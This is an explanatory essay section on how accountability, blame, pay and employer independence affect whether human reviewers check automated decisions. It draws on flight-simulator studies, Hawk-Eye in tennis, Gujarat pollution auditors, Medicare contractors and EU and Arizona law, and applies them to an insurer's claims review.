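### Whether accountability makes people check

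Much of the evidence on accountability and automation comes from simulated flights. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka had 80 students each complete eight short flights on a computer. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six, compared with 0.2 among students who had to watch the instruments themselves.

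The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.9 of them on average. They had learned beforehand that the instruments were always right and the aid sometimes wasn't, so they could have avoided all of these errors by checking the instruments. They also underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Telling such people that the software makes mistakes would add little to what they already believe.

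Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, describe two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots, on whether accountability reduces these errors. In both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check its output and made significantly fewer errors.

But when researchers made some airline pilots accountable in a simulator, it had no significant effect on how they performed. A difference appeared only when the researchers later sorted the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. This is weaker evidence that accountability causes checking, because the researchers did not control who felt accountable. A conscientious pilot probably feels accountable and double-checks the instruments under any rules. A pilot who has just double-checked everything may also be more inclined to say he feels accountable.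 And researchers who look for patterns after the planned comparison has failed have more chances to find one by luck.

Accountability may still be useful despite the failed comparison. Airline pilots presumably already feel responsible for their flying, so an experimenter's instructions may add little. Imposed accountability did seem to help in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, where 52 students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task using an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable for their performance.

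An insurer shouldn't expect much from a memo reminding experienced reviewers of their responsibility, and it shouldn't rely on their own accounts of what they checked. The airline pilots tended to remember seeing cues that they would have expected but that weren't there. An honest reviewer could likewise remember reading a clause she had skipped.

### Blame that depends on the software's advice

Managers may also blame a reviewer more for a mistake she made by going against the software's advice than for one she made by following it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyzes how this affects her decisions.

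Suppose the software recommends refusing a claim, but after reading the file, the reviewer thinks there is a 70% chance that the policy covers it. A wrong refusal and a wrong payment would each cost her $100. Her manager then adds $200 to the penalty for any mistake she makes by overruling the software.

| Her decision | Loss if the claim is covered | Loss if it isn't covered | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
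| Uphold the refusal | $100 | $0 | $70 |
| Overrule it, without the extra blame | $0 | $100 | $30 |
| Overrule it, with the extra blame | $0 | $300 | $90 |

The extra blame leads the reviewer to uphold a refusal by the software that she believes is probably wrong and would otherwise overrule. More time or training wouldn't change her decision, because she has already read the file and formed a sensible opinion.

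In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, she overrules a recommended refusal only if the chance that the claim isn't covered is at most

c_I / (c_I + c_II + Δ),

where c_I is her loss from a wrong refusal, c_II is her loss from a wrong payment and Δ (delta) is the extra loss for a wrong payment made against the advice. In the example the limit is 50% without the extra blame and 25% with it, so she has to be at least 75% sure that the claim is covered before she overrules the software.

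The insurer loses too, because it no longer benefits from what she knows. McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate this with an example in which a person and a machine are each given a different number between 0 and 1. In insurance terms, a claim isn't covered if the two numbers add up to 1 or more, and the machine recommends refusal whenever its own number is above one half. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the person should overrule a refusal whenever her number is a quarter or less, and her decisions on these claims will be wrong 12.5% of the time. If a mistake against the advice is three times as bad for her as one in line with it, she overrules only when her number is an eighth or less, and her decisions are wrong 15.6% of the time.

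The distortion is worst in difficult cases, where any decision might turn out wrong and following the recommendation is the safest way to avoid blame. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the distortion can be so bad that people would decide better with no recommendation at all. They suggest designing the software to show no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain, so that reviewers have nothing to contradict. For a claims queue, removing the extra $200 is simpler.

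Some insurers may add this extra blame without noticing. A reviewer who misses an error has, by definition, wrongly agreed with the software, so a manager who accepts "the system said so" as an excuse will excuse every miss. The expected penalty for a miss is then zero, regardless of the disciplinary policy. False flags always contradict the software, so the manager still blames the reviewer for them.

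The clearest evidence that advice can work as an excuse comes from bail hearings, where judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Albright, which found that lenient recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the information about risk stayed the same, so the judges weren't just learning something new about the defendant. This result is consistent with what Almog and colleagues call reputational cover. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed a lenient recommendation can blame the recommendation. But judges might also follow recommendations to save thought, which would produce a similar pattern.

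Fear of criticism can also make people less willing to follow a machine's advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) paid 220 people to classify 50 blurred images. They gave an answer, saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They could also win a $5 bonus, which depended only on whether one randomly chosen answer was correct. Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won. Half knew that the caller would also compare how often they had switched with the average. This group switched 4.5 percentage points less often than the others, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower.

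The caller was a stranger with no power over their pay, so even mild scrutiny of how often people agree with an AI can make their decisions worse. An insurer that publishes a ranking of reviewers by how rarely or how often they flag anything would invite the same problem. It should ask whether a reviewer had good grounds for her decision, and apply the same standard whether or not she agreed with the software.

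### How tennis umpires changed their mistakes

Blame can also change which mistakes people make without making them more careful. In professional tennis, line judges call balls in or out, and since 2006 players at many tournaments have been able to challenge a call. The Hawk-Eye camera system then works out where the ball landed, and a screen shows the result to the whole stadium. Here the person decides first and the machine reviews, which is the reverse of the claims queue.

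Almog and colleagues compared 109 men's matches played before challenges were introduced with 589 played after. Hawk-Eye had recorded where the balls landed in both periods, so they could identify unchallenged mistakes. Before challenges, officials wrongly called "in" about 25% of balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. This share rose by 8.6 percentage points after challenges began. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the share wrongly called "out" fell by 4.1 points.

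This is probably because the two mistakes have different consequences for the officials. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the point is normally over. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. Officials seem to have avoided the more awkward reversal, even though it was less common. Hawk-Eye corrected 34% of wrong "in" calls near the line but only 22% of wrong "out" calls.

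The comparison is limited because tournaments weren't randomly chosen to allow challenges, and most of the matches without them came earlier. The change in wrong "in" calls exceeds the change in wrong "out" calls just inside the line by 14.5 points. When Almog and colleagues looked only at tournaments they had observed in both periods, this gap shrank to 10.2 points and could be due to chance (p-value 0.15). They found that after a public reversal, officials leaned away from the mistake they had just made, more strongly if it had been a wrong "out" call. This supports their explanation, although players don't choose their challenges at random either.

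Officials showed no sign of relying on Hawk-Eye to do their work for them. Among balls within 100 mm of the line, their mistake rate fell by 1.1 percentage points, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Claims reviewers have an even stronger reason to prefer one mistake to another, because people complain about wrong refusals but rarely about overpayments. Suppose the insurer penalises each discovered miss by $1,000, and 10% of missed wrong refusals are discovered but only 1% of missed overpayments. The expected penalty is then $100 for missing a wrong refusal and $10 for missing an overpayment. If 2% of refusals and 2% of payments are wrong, and a reviewer checks decisions only when the expected penalty for missing an error is at least $70, she will read the refusals and approve the payments unread. Complaints fall, and the insurer may conclude that the penalty has worked, even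 though overpayments continue as before.

That result might suit claimants, and some insurers might accept it. But an insurer that wants reviewers to catch both kinds of error can't rely on complaints alone to assign blame. It has to examine payments and refusals at the same rate.

### Several reviewers in a row

Many organisations respond to misses by adding a second reviewer, which can weaken the first one's reason to check. Suppose two claims reviewers see each file in turn, and each faces an expected penalty of $100 for every wrong decision issued under their names. If the second reviewer checks everything, he catches 80% of the errors the first one misses. A miss then costs the first reviewer only $20 on average, well below the $70 needed to make checking worthwhile, so she stops checking.

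If she checks everything instead, only about 0.4% of the decisions she passes on are wrong. The second reviewer would need an expected penalty of about $315 to read them, so he doesn't. At best, the insurer pays two people for one check, and if each assumes the other is reading the files, neither checks. Sharing the blame equally makes matters worse, because each reviewer then faces an expected penalty of $50 and has no reason to check even when the other doesn't.

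Experimental evidence also gives little support for relying on a second person. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. Crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation hadn't announced and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. People trained about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events. The study doesn't show whether crew members relied on each other or overlooked the same things.

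A second review also makes it harder to tell afterwards whether the first reviewer did her job. *Washed Out by the Crowd* (Ye, 2026) models this problem with an analyst whose report passes through a series of later reviewers. The analyst's effort makes the first report more likely to be right, but the employer can't observe that effort. Two probabilities describe the later review. S is the chance that a correct first report leads to a correct final decision, and R is the chance that a wrong first report does, because a later reviewer corrects it.

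An employer who knows the truth and the final decision can judge the analyst by whether the two match. If effort raises the accuracy of the first report by Δ₀, it raises the chance of a correct final decision by Δ₀(S − R). When later reviewers fix nearly every error, R is close to S, so this increase is close to zero and the final decision is usually right whether or not the analyst made an effort.

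An employer that has kept the first report can instead judge her by whether it survived the review. Her effort raises the chance of survival by Δ₀(S + R − 1). Ye shows that judging her by survival gives the stronger incentive when later reviewers repair more than half of the wrong reports. If they approve everything, S is 1 and R is 0, so every report survives regardless of her effort.

In the claims example, checking raises the reviewer's accuracy from 98% to 99.6% and costs her $1.12 per file. We assume that the second reviewer never overturns a correct decision and that every reversal or final error becomes known.

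| Share of her misses that the second reviewer corrects | Penalty needed per wrong final decision | Penalty needed each time he overrules her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $70 | No penalty works |
| 50% | $140 | $140 |
| 80% | $350 | $87.50 |
| 100% | No penalty works | $70 |

Penalising a reviewer every time a second reviewer reverses her decision would be unfair if the second reviewer makes even a few mistakes. Suppose he wrongly overturns 1% of right decisions. In 300 files from a careful reviewer, he would overturn about three right decisions and one wrong one, so three-quarters of his reversals would be errors. Somebody therefore has to decide who was right before anyone is penalised.

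Ye's model is theoretical and the paper is a preliminary draft, but it suggests that an employer who can establish both the first report and the truth can judge the analyst directly and ignore what happened later. An insurer should therefore save each reviewer's decision before passing the file on, and judge that decision as if nobody else were going to read the file. It can also ask the two reviewers different questions, such as whether the policy covers the treatment and whether the invoice is genuine, so that neither can leave the work to the other.

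### A rule for penalties

A workable rule is to penalise reviewers only for failed checks, whether or not the decision later turns out to be right. A reviewer fails a check if she skips a step the insurer requires for that kind of file without giving a sensible reason, or if she approves a decision she knows is wrong. For a refusal, the required steps might be to read the exclusion the software relied on, compare it with the invoice and ask for any document that the policy mentions but the file lacks.

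| What happened | Failed check? | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| She approved the decision without opening the policy, and it was wrong | Yes | Applies the penalty |
| She approved the decision without opening the policy, and it was right | Yes | Applies the same penalty |
| She took every step, and nothing in the file revealed the error | No | Finds out what was missing from the file |
| She took every step and overlooked a visible error | No | Shows her the error, and retrains her if her catch rate is low |
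| She chose a reasonable reading of an unclear clause | No | Clarifies the clause |
| Her quota left no time for the required steps | No | Reduces the quota |

The rule doesn't punish her for overlooking a visible error after a proper check, because even a careful reviewer in the example misses one error in five. If she overlooks far more than that, planted errors will show it more reliably than complaints will. She may then need training or different work, but a fine won't improve her ability to spot errors or her knowledge of the policy.

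The insurer can still set a higher penalty for files where a mistake would do more harm, as long as the reviewer could see that harm was at stake at the time. Skipping the check on a refused cancer treatment is worse than skipping it on a refused $20 prescription, even if both refusals were right.

The insurer should collect evidence before anyone complains. It should keep the file as the reviewer saw it, the software's output, a log of which documents she opened and for how long, any reason she gave, and the number of files waiting for her that day. It should keep the same records for managers who set quotas, since they cause some failed checks.

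De Chiara and colleagues consider a similar legal rule, under which experts who use an AI system can avoid liability by supervising it. They note that this rule can be demanding because a court has to be able to verify the supervision. An insurer can verify it more easily because its reviewers work on screens that the insurer controls.

The insurer can't count on supervisors to ignore a bad result, so the person who judges a check shouldn't know how the case turned out. The insurer can remove the complaint from the file, mix the file with ordinary ones from the same month, and ask an experienced reviewer from another team which checks were adequate. This is easier for missed errors than for Sam's investigation, because his supervisor already knew what he had found. If this reviewer judges a check adequate, the insurer shouldn't reopen the question after revealing the harm.

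Most of the files in these batches should come from a random sample of approvals, so that leaving a file unread is a risk for the reviewer even if nobody complains. Suppose the insurer examines one approval in 50, which is about two a day for each reviewer, and pays her $7.50 per catch to offset the effort of flagging. Checking a file then costs her $1. To make reading worthwhile, the penalty per failed check must be just over $50 if the assessor recognises every unread file, or just over $100 if the assessor recognises only half.

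The penalty needed for an unread file doesn't rise as the software improves, because leaving a file unread is a failed check whether or not the file contains an error. A penalty for discovered misses would have to be about $6,325 at an error rate of 0.2%. Judging the process is therefore fairer to careful reviewers, and it allows a penalty that people can afford to be large enough to matter.

### Box-ticking

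One objection is that reviewers will learn to satisfy the assessor instead of looking for errors. Opening and closing two documents takes the claims reviewer ten seconds and costs her about four cents, while reading them costs her $1. If the assessor looks only at the log, the reviewer can pass every examination without reading the documents.

Reviewers may record steps they haven't taken. This is a serious risk, and a longer checklist would increase it by leaving less time for reading. The insurer should keep the list of required steps short and use planted errors to test whether reviewers take them. If a reviewer has perfect records but catches only five of 25 planted errors, and all 25 were visible in documents she opened, she is probably not reading those documents. Ye's point about agreement also applies to checklists, because a box that everybody ticks on every file can't be used to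 measure effort.

The insurer could also ask the reviewer questions that are hard to answer without reading the file. On one approval in 20, chosen at random, the screen could close the file and prompt her to enter which clause applied and what the treatment was for. She would see about five of these prompts a day. The answers differ from file to file, so she can't paste in the same sentence each time. Nobody appears to have tested this in a claims queue, but a trial on one team would cost little.

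Outcome accountability has the same problem. A reviewer who fears complaints can flag refused claims from people who seem likely to complain and let overpayments through, which is no closer to what the insurer wants than ticking boxes.

Process accountability works less well when nobody knows which steps reveal the software's errors, for instance after a major update. The insurer may then be enforcing the wrong steps, and reviewers who follow them will miss errors that a freer search might have caught. The insurer can reduce this risk by letting reviewers depart from the list if they record why, and by using each discovered miss to revise the list. After the complaint about the scan, for example, it could require reviewers to ask for the doctor's referral whenever an invoice mentions screening. The reviewer who approved that refusal would keep her clean record, because the requirement would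 apply only to later reviews.

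## Deciding who employs and pays the reviewer

The bonuses and penalties described so far help an insurer that wants its reviewers to catch errors, but an insurer may prefer some errors to go unnoticed. When a reviewer catches a wrongly refused claim, for example, the insurer has to pay it.

Suppose the software wrongly refuses a $400 claim. At an error rate of 2%, finding and flagging the error costs about $70 in reviewers' time and effort, and the insurer then owes the patient $400. If no reviewer catches the error, the insurer pays only $20 on average, assuming that 5% of patients appeal (Cigna's estimate for its own refusals) and every appeal succeeds.

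| Error | Cost to the insurer if a reviewer catches it | Cost to the insurer if she misses it | Patient's average loss if she misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 claim wrongly refused | $470 | $20 | $380 |
| $400 claim wrongly paid | $70 | $400 | None |

An insurer that considered only its own money would have its reviewers check payments but not refusals. Reviewers do the opposite if they face penalties only for errors that lead to complaints.

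A regulator could fine the insurer for each wrong refusal found on appeal, but the fine would have to exceed $9,000 on a $400 claim before the insurer gained by catching these errors. The table also leaves out some of the harm, since a patient whose insurer refuses a treatment in advance may go without it.

Insurers do have other reasons to avoid wrong refusals. Customers may leave, and patients may sue, as Cigna's did. But people choosing an insurer can't see how many of its refusals are wrong, so competition probably does little to correct the problem.

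The conflict is weaker in businesses that suffer directly from their own errors. A software company whose faulty update takes down its own service may lose customers within hours, so it has good reason to pay reviewers for catching errors. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan has less reason to, because it loses some interest while the applicant may lose a house.

An employer that benefits when reviewers miss errors can announce a bonus for catching them and then reject most of the errors reviewers flag, so that hardly anyone earns it. To prevent this, an outside party has to either change what the employer gains from a caught error or remove the employer's control over the reviewer's pay and job.

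### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experiment on making reviewers independent of the companies they review comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), farmers sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop factories from dumping waste into an irrigation canal. In response, the High Court ordered outside audits of polluting plants. The state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, didn't have enough staff to inspect them all itself.

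Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The rules required auditors to have relevant degrees and get a new certificate every two years, and they could lose the certificate over a false report. But a plant that disliked an honest reading could hire somebody else the following year.

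Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, and most of the plants made textiles. So some auditors were probably writing reports without taking all the measurements, much as a claims reviewer might approve a file without reading it.

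The researchers worked with the board to test a different system. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for this type of audit and randomly chose about half of them. In 2009 and 2010, these plants had to accept four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
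3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. The researchers call these repeat readings back-checks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

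The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Late in the second year, the researchers also secretly back-checked some of these plants to compare false reports under both systems.

| Result | Plant hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Airborne particle readings that auditors placed just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
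| Airborne particle readings that back-checks placed just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

("Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.)

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Roughly three plants in ten filed no report in a given year, and adjusting for this lowers the estimated reduction from 23 to 19 percentage points.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems. Auditors reported a reading as within the limit 18 percentage points less often when the plant hadn't hired them, so the new system didn't work simply by attracting more honest auditors.

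Plants also polluted less once auditors reported more honestly. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28% and attributes it to declines in both air and water pollutants. However, the decline in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence is good only for water pollution.

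The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

The board's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants cleaned up most. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in less than 10% of cases when readings were up to one and a half times the limit. Similarly, an insurer would have little reason to fear honest reports about its wrong refusals unless a regulator acted on them.

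Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures rest on strong assumptions and leave out some of the plants' costs.

### How much of the effect came from pay

Because the plants got all four changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The researchers say they had too few plants to test the changes separately, and that some of the changes probably wouldn't work alone. If plants could still choose their auditors, a fixed fee wouldn't stop them from looking for a lenient one. Random assignment without back-checks would leave auditors free to take bribes. Back-checks alone would do little if auditors could still attract business with a reputation for leniency.

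Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. The average fee rose by about 21,000 rupees, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that travelling to a plant and taking the samples cost about 26,000. An auditor who had been inventing readings would therefore have earned more by keeping the higher fee and continuing to invent them.

Some evidence suggests that pay for accuracy helped. Reported pollution gradually fell during the first year at plants under the new system. It then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of the second year, when the accuracy payments began. The researchers interpret this as auditors becoming more truthful.

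But all auditors in the new system became eligible for the payments at the same time, so there was no ineligible group in that system to compare them with. The researchers had also just shown auditors how accurate their first-year readings were, to explain the formula, and this feedback could have produced part of the jump. Auditors in the new system had reported more pollution from the beginning of 2009, a year before their pay depended on accuracy. Independence and back-checks, with a fee that covered the work, therefore seem to have improved reporting a good deal without a bonus.

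Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide in 2015, using software to allocate auditors. But according to 3ie, the on-site back-checks still hadn't started in 2019, and the board's officials were only examining the reports. By the researchers' reasoning, this gives plants and auditors room to make private deals. The experiment supports the full package, but it is unclear how well the cheaper version without back-checks works.

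### Medicare contractors who keep a share

Medicare, the US public health insurer for older and disabled people, pays some of its reviewers for each error they catch. It loses money when it pays for an unnecessary hospital stay, so it has a strong incentive to catch these errors. In 2011, it directed four private firms, known as recovery audit contractors, to look for such stays and reclaim the payments.

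*Monitoring for Waste* (Shi, 2023) describes how contractors review Medicare payments to hospitals. Their software flags suspicious claims, and then a nurse or medical coder usually reads the hospital's records and decides whether the payment was right. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found no error, 37% found an overpayment and 6% found an underpayment. The contractor receives 9% to 12.5% of the money it reclaims.

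Shi compared neighbouring hospitals on opposite sides of the borders between contractors' regions, because some contractors audited far more than others. She estimates that each dollar Medicare spent on the audits saved it $24 to $29. About 89% of the savings came from patients whom hospitals no longer admitted, and only 11% from reclaimed payments.

Fewer admissions could mean that hospitals were turning away people who needed care. Shi tested this with a 2013 rule that stopped contractors from questioning the need for an admission if the patient's stay spanned two midnights. Someone who arrived at an emergency department just after midnight was less likely to reach the second midnight than someone who arrived just before, so admitting them carried a greater risk of an audit. Florida hospitals began admitting fewer of these later arrivals, but Shi found no evidence that these patients returned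 to hospital more often within 30 days. This is reassuring, although the data didn't include deaths.

The audits also added to hospitals' administrative costs, by between $178 and $218 for every $1,000 that Medicare saved, mostly in the first year. Some of this money went on software that helps doctors judge whether Medicare will consider an admission necessary. By 2015, Medicare had scaled the audits back sharply and paused the programme to look into complaints from hospitals and others.

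The contractors' fee depends on what Medicare reclaims after appeals, so they don't profit from findings that a hospital gets overturned. But this only weakly deters false flags. Suppose a contractor with a 10% fee thinks a demand for repayment of a $6,000 hospital stay has a 20% chance of surviving an appeal. It can expect to earn $120 by making the demand. If the hospital wins, the contractor loses the fee and whatever it spent defending its decision, but the hospital still has to pay for the appeal. A charge for false flags, like the one discussed earlier for individual reviewers, would make the contractor share that cost.

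Contingency fees are also much better suited to recovering the payer's money than to protecting patients. A contractor that catches an overpayment is paid from the money it recovers, but catching a wrong refusal would cost a private insurer both the claim and the fee, so insurers are unlikely to hire contractors for that voluntarily. The Gujarat auditors had a more balanced incentive, because their pay depended on matching an independent reading and not on how many violations they found.

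### Choosing among four employers

An insurer or its regulator could assign the review of automated decisions to the claims department's staff, a separate unit within the company, an outside auditor or a public body.

| Reviewer | Who gains from a catch | Who can dismiss the reviewer | Expertise lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line staff in the claims department | The claimant, if the error was a refusal, or the insurer, if it was a payment; their own manager mostly sees a delay | The head of claims | None |
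| Separate internal unit | The same people, and the unit, if the board judges it by the errors it finds | The board or chief executive | Some daily contact with claims |
| Outside auditor | The auditor too, if its fee rewards catches or accuracy | The insurer, if it hires the auditor; the regulator, if it assigns one | Familiarity with the insurer's policies and software |
| Public body | The claimant, and officials whose job is to find errors | The government | The same familiarity, and specialists whom the body can't afford to employ |

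Putting reviewers in a separate internal unit protects them from a head of claims who cares mainly about speed. This can work well for overpayments, which the company wants to catch anyway. But the company still saves money when the unit misses a wrong refusal, so the arrangement doesn't resolve the conflict between the company and its patients.

If an insurer chooses and pays an outside auditor, that auditor may be no more independent than the insurer's own staff, as the old system in Gujarat showed. Duflo and colleagues write that in every audit market they know of, the company under review hires its auditor directly. They suggest that large, well-known audit firms might have more to lose from a false report, but add that US experience gives little reason to rely on reputation alone.

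Assigning auditors at random reduces expertise, because each new auditor has to learn how the company works. Duflo and colleagues therefore suggest assignments of more than a year when this takes a long time. A health insurer's policies and software are probably complicated enough to justify that. The regulator could, for example, draw lots every three years and forbid the insurer to end the contract early.

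A public body doesn't depend on the insurer for money, but it may not have enough staff, as the pollution board in Gujarat found. It also isn't independent when the government makes the automated decisions. A Home Office official who reviews the recommendations of a Home Office tool works for the department that wants to clear the backlog. A court or an ombudsman would be more independent but know less about the tool.

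These arrangements can be combined. The insurer's own staff could keep reviewing every file, while an outside auditor chosen by the regulator rereads a random sample. The insurer's 20 claims reviewers handle 2,000 files a day, so a sample of one in 50 is 40 files. Even at ten minutes per file, one person can reread them in under seven hours.

The regulator would then charge the insurer for each wrong refusal that the insurer missed and the auditor found in the sample. If the auditor notices 80% of errors, each one it finds represents about 62 that the insurer missed. Leaving appeals aside, a charge of about $29,000 would make the insurer prefer to catch wrong refusals at $470 each. A claims reviewer couldn't pay that much, but an insurer could, and the charge would give it a reason to offer reviewers a bonus and a sensible quota.

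The auditor would need supervision too. As in Gujarat, a second auditor could reread a fifth of the sample, or eight files a day, and the first auditor's pay could depend partly on how often the two agreed. The insurer would presumably contest many of the charges, so the regulator would have to budget for appeals. Nobody appears to have tried this arrangement for automated insurance decisions.

### What the law requires of employers

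Laws on human review mostly specify who must review a decision and what powers that person needs. They contain much less about whether the reviewer has any reason to use those powers.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers to build the AI systems it classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, override their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions pay, quotas or protection from dismissal. A reviewer with a few seconds per file might argue that she lacks the necessary support, but the Act sets no minimum review time.

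These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026. According to Leaseurope, which represents the European leasing industry, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into other products. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses covered by the first date, so banks have over a year to prepare. Health insurers may not have to follow the rules for much of their claims software, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in health insurance but not claims.

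Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. European regulators said in 2018 guidance that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The test in UK law is similarly whether there was meaningful human involvement.

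This gives the employer an indirect incentive, because if its reviewers approve everything unread, a regulator can treat the decisions as solely automated, and the employer must then meet stricter conditions. The strength of the incentive depends on how likely the regulator is to find out, and the ICO's inquiry into recruitment suggests that many employers wrongly believe they already comply.

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires a health insurer's medical director to individually review a claim before the insurer may deny it as medically unnecessary. According to the legislature's summary, the director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. The same rules apply to prior authorisation and took effect on 1 July 2026.

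Descriptions of the law sometimes go further than its wording. The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) says that the law prohibits insurers from using AI as the final decision-maker. An earlier version of the bill would have completely banned using AI to refuse such claims. The version that passed apparently still allows a director to consult software, as long as she doesn't rely on it alone.

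The requirement for individual review would make it hard to defend signing refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors did according to ProPublica. But the provisions in the official summary don't cover how insurers pay medical directors, how many refusals insurers may ask each director to review, or who can dismiss a director. An insurer could ask a director to review 240 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every two minutes, and base her bonus on finishing them.

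Regulators could still learn something about these incentives from the insurer's records. ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules* reports that Arizona no longer requires medical directors to sign refusals of prior authorisation, but insurers must keep a record of which director was responsible. A regulator could count the refusals under each director's name to estimate how much time she had for each, then ask the insurer how it sets her workload and pay.
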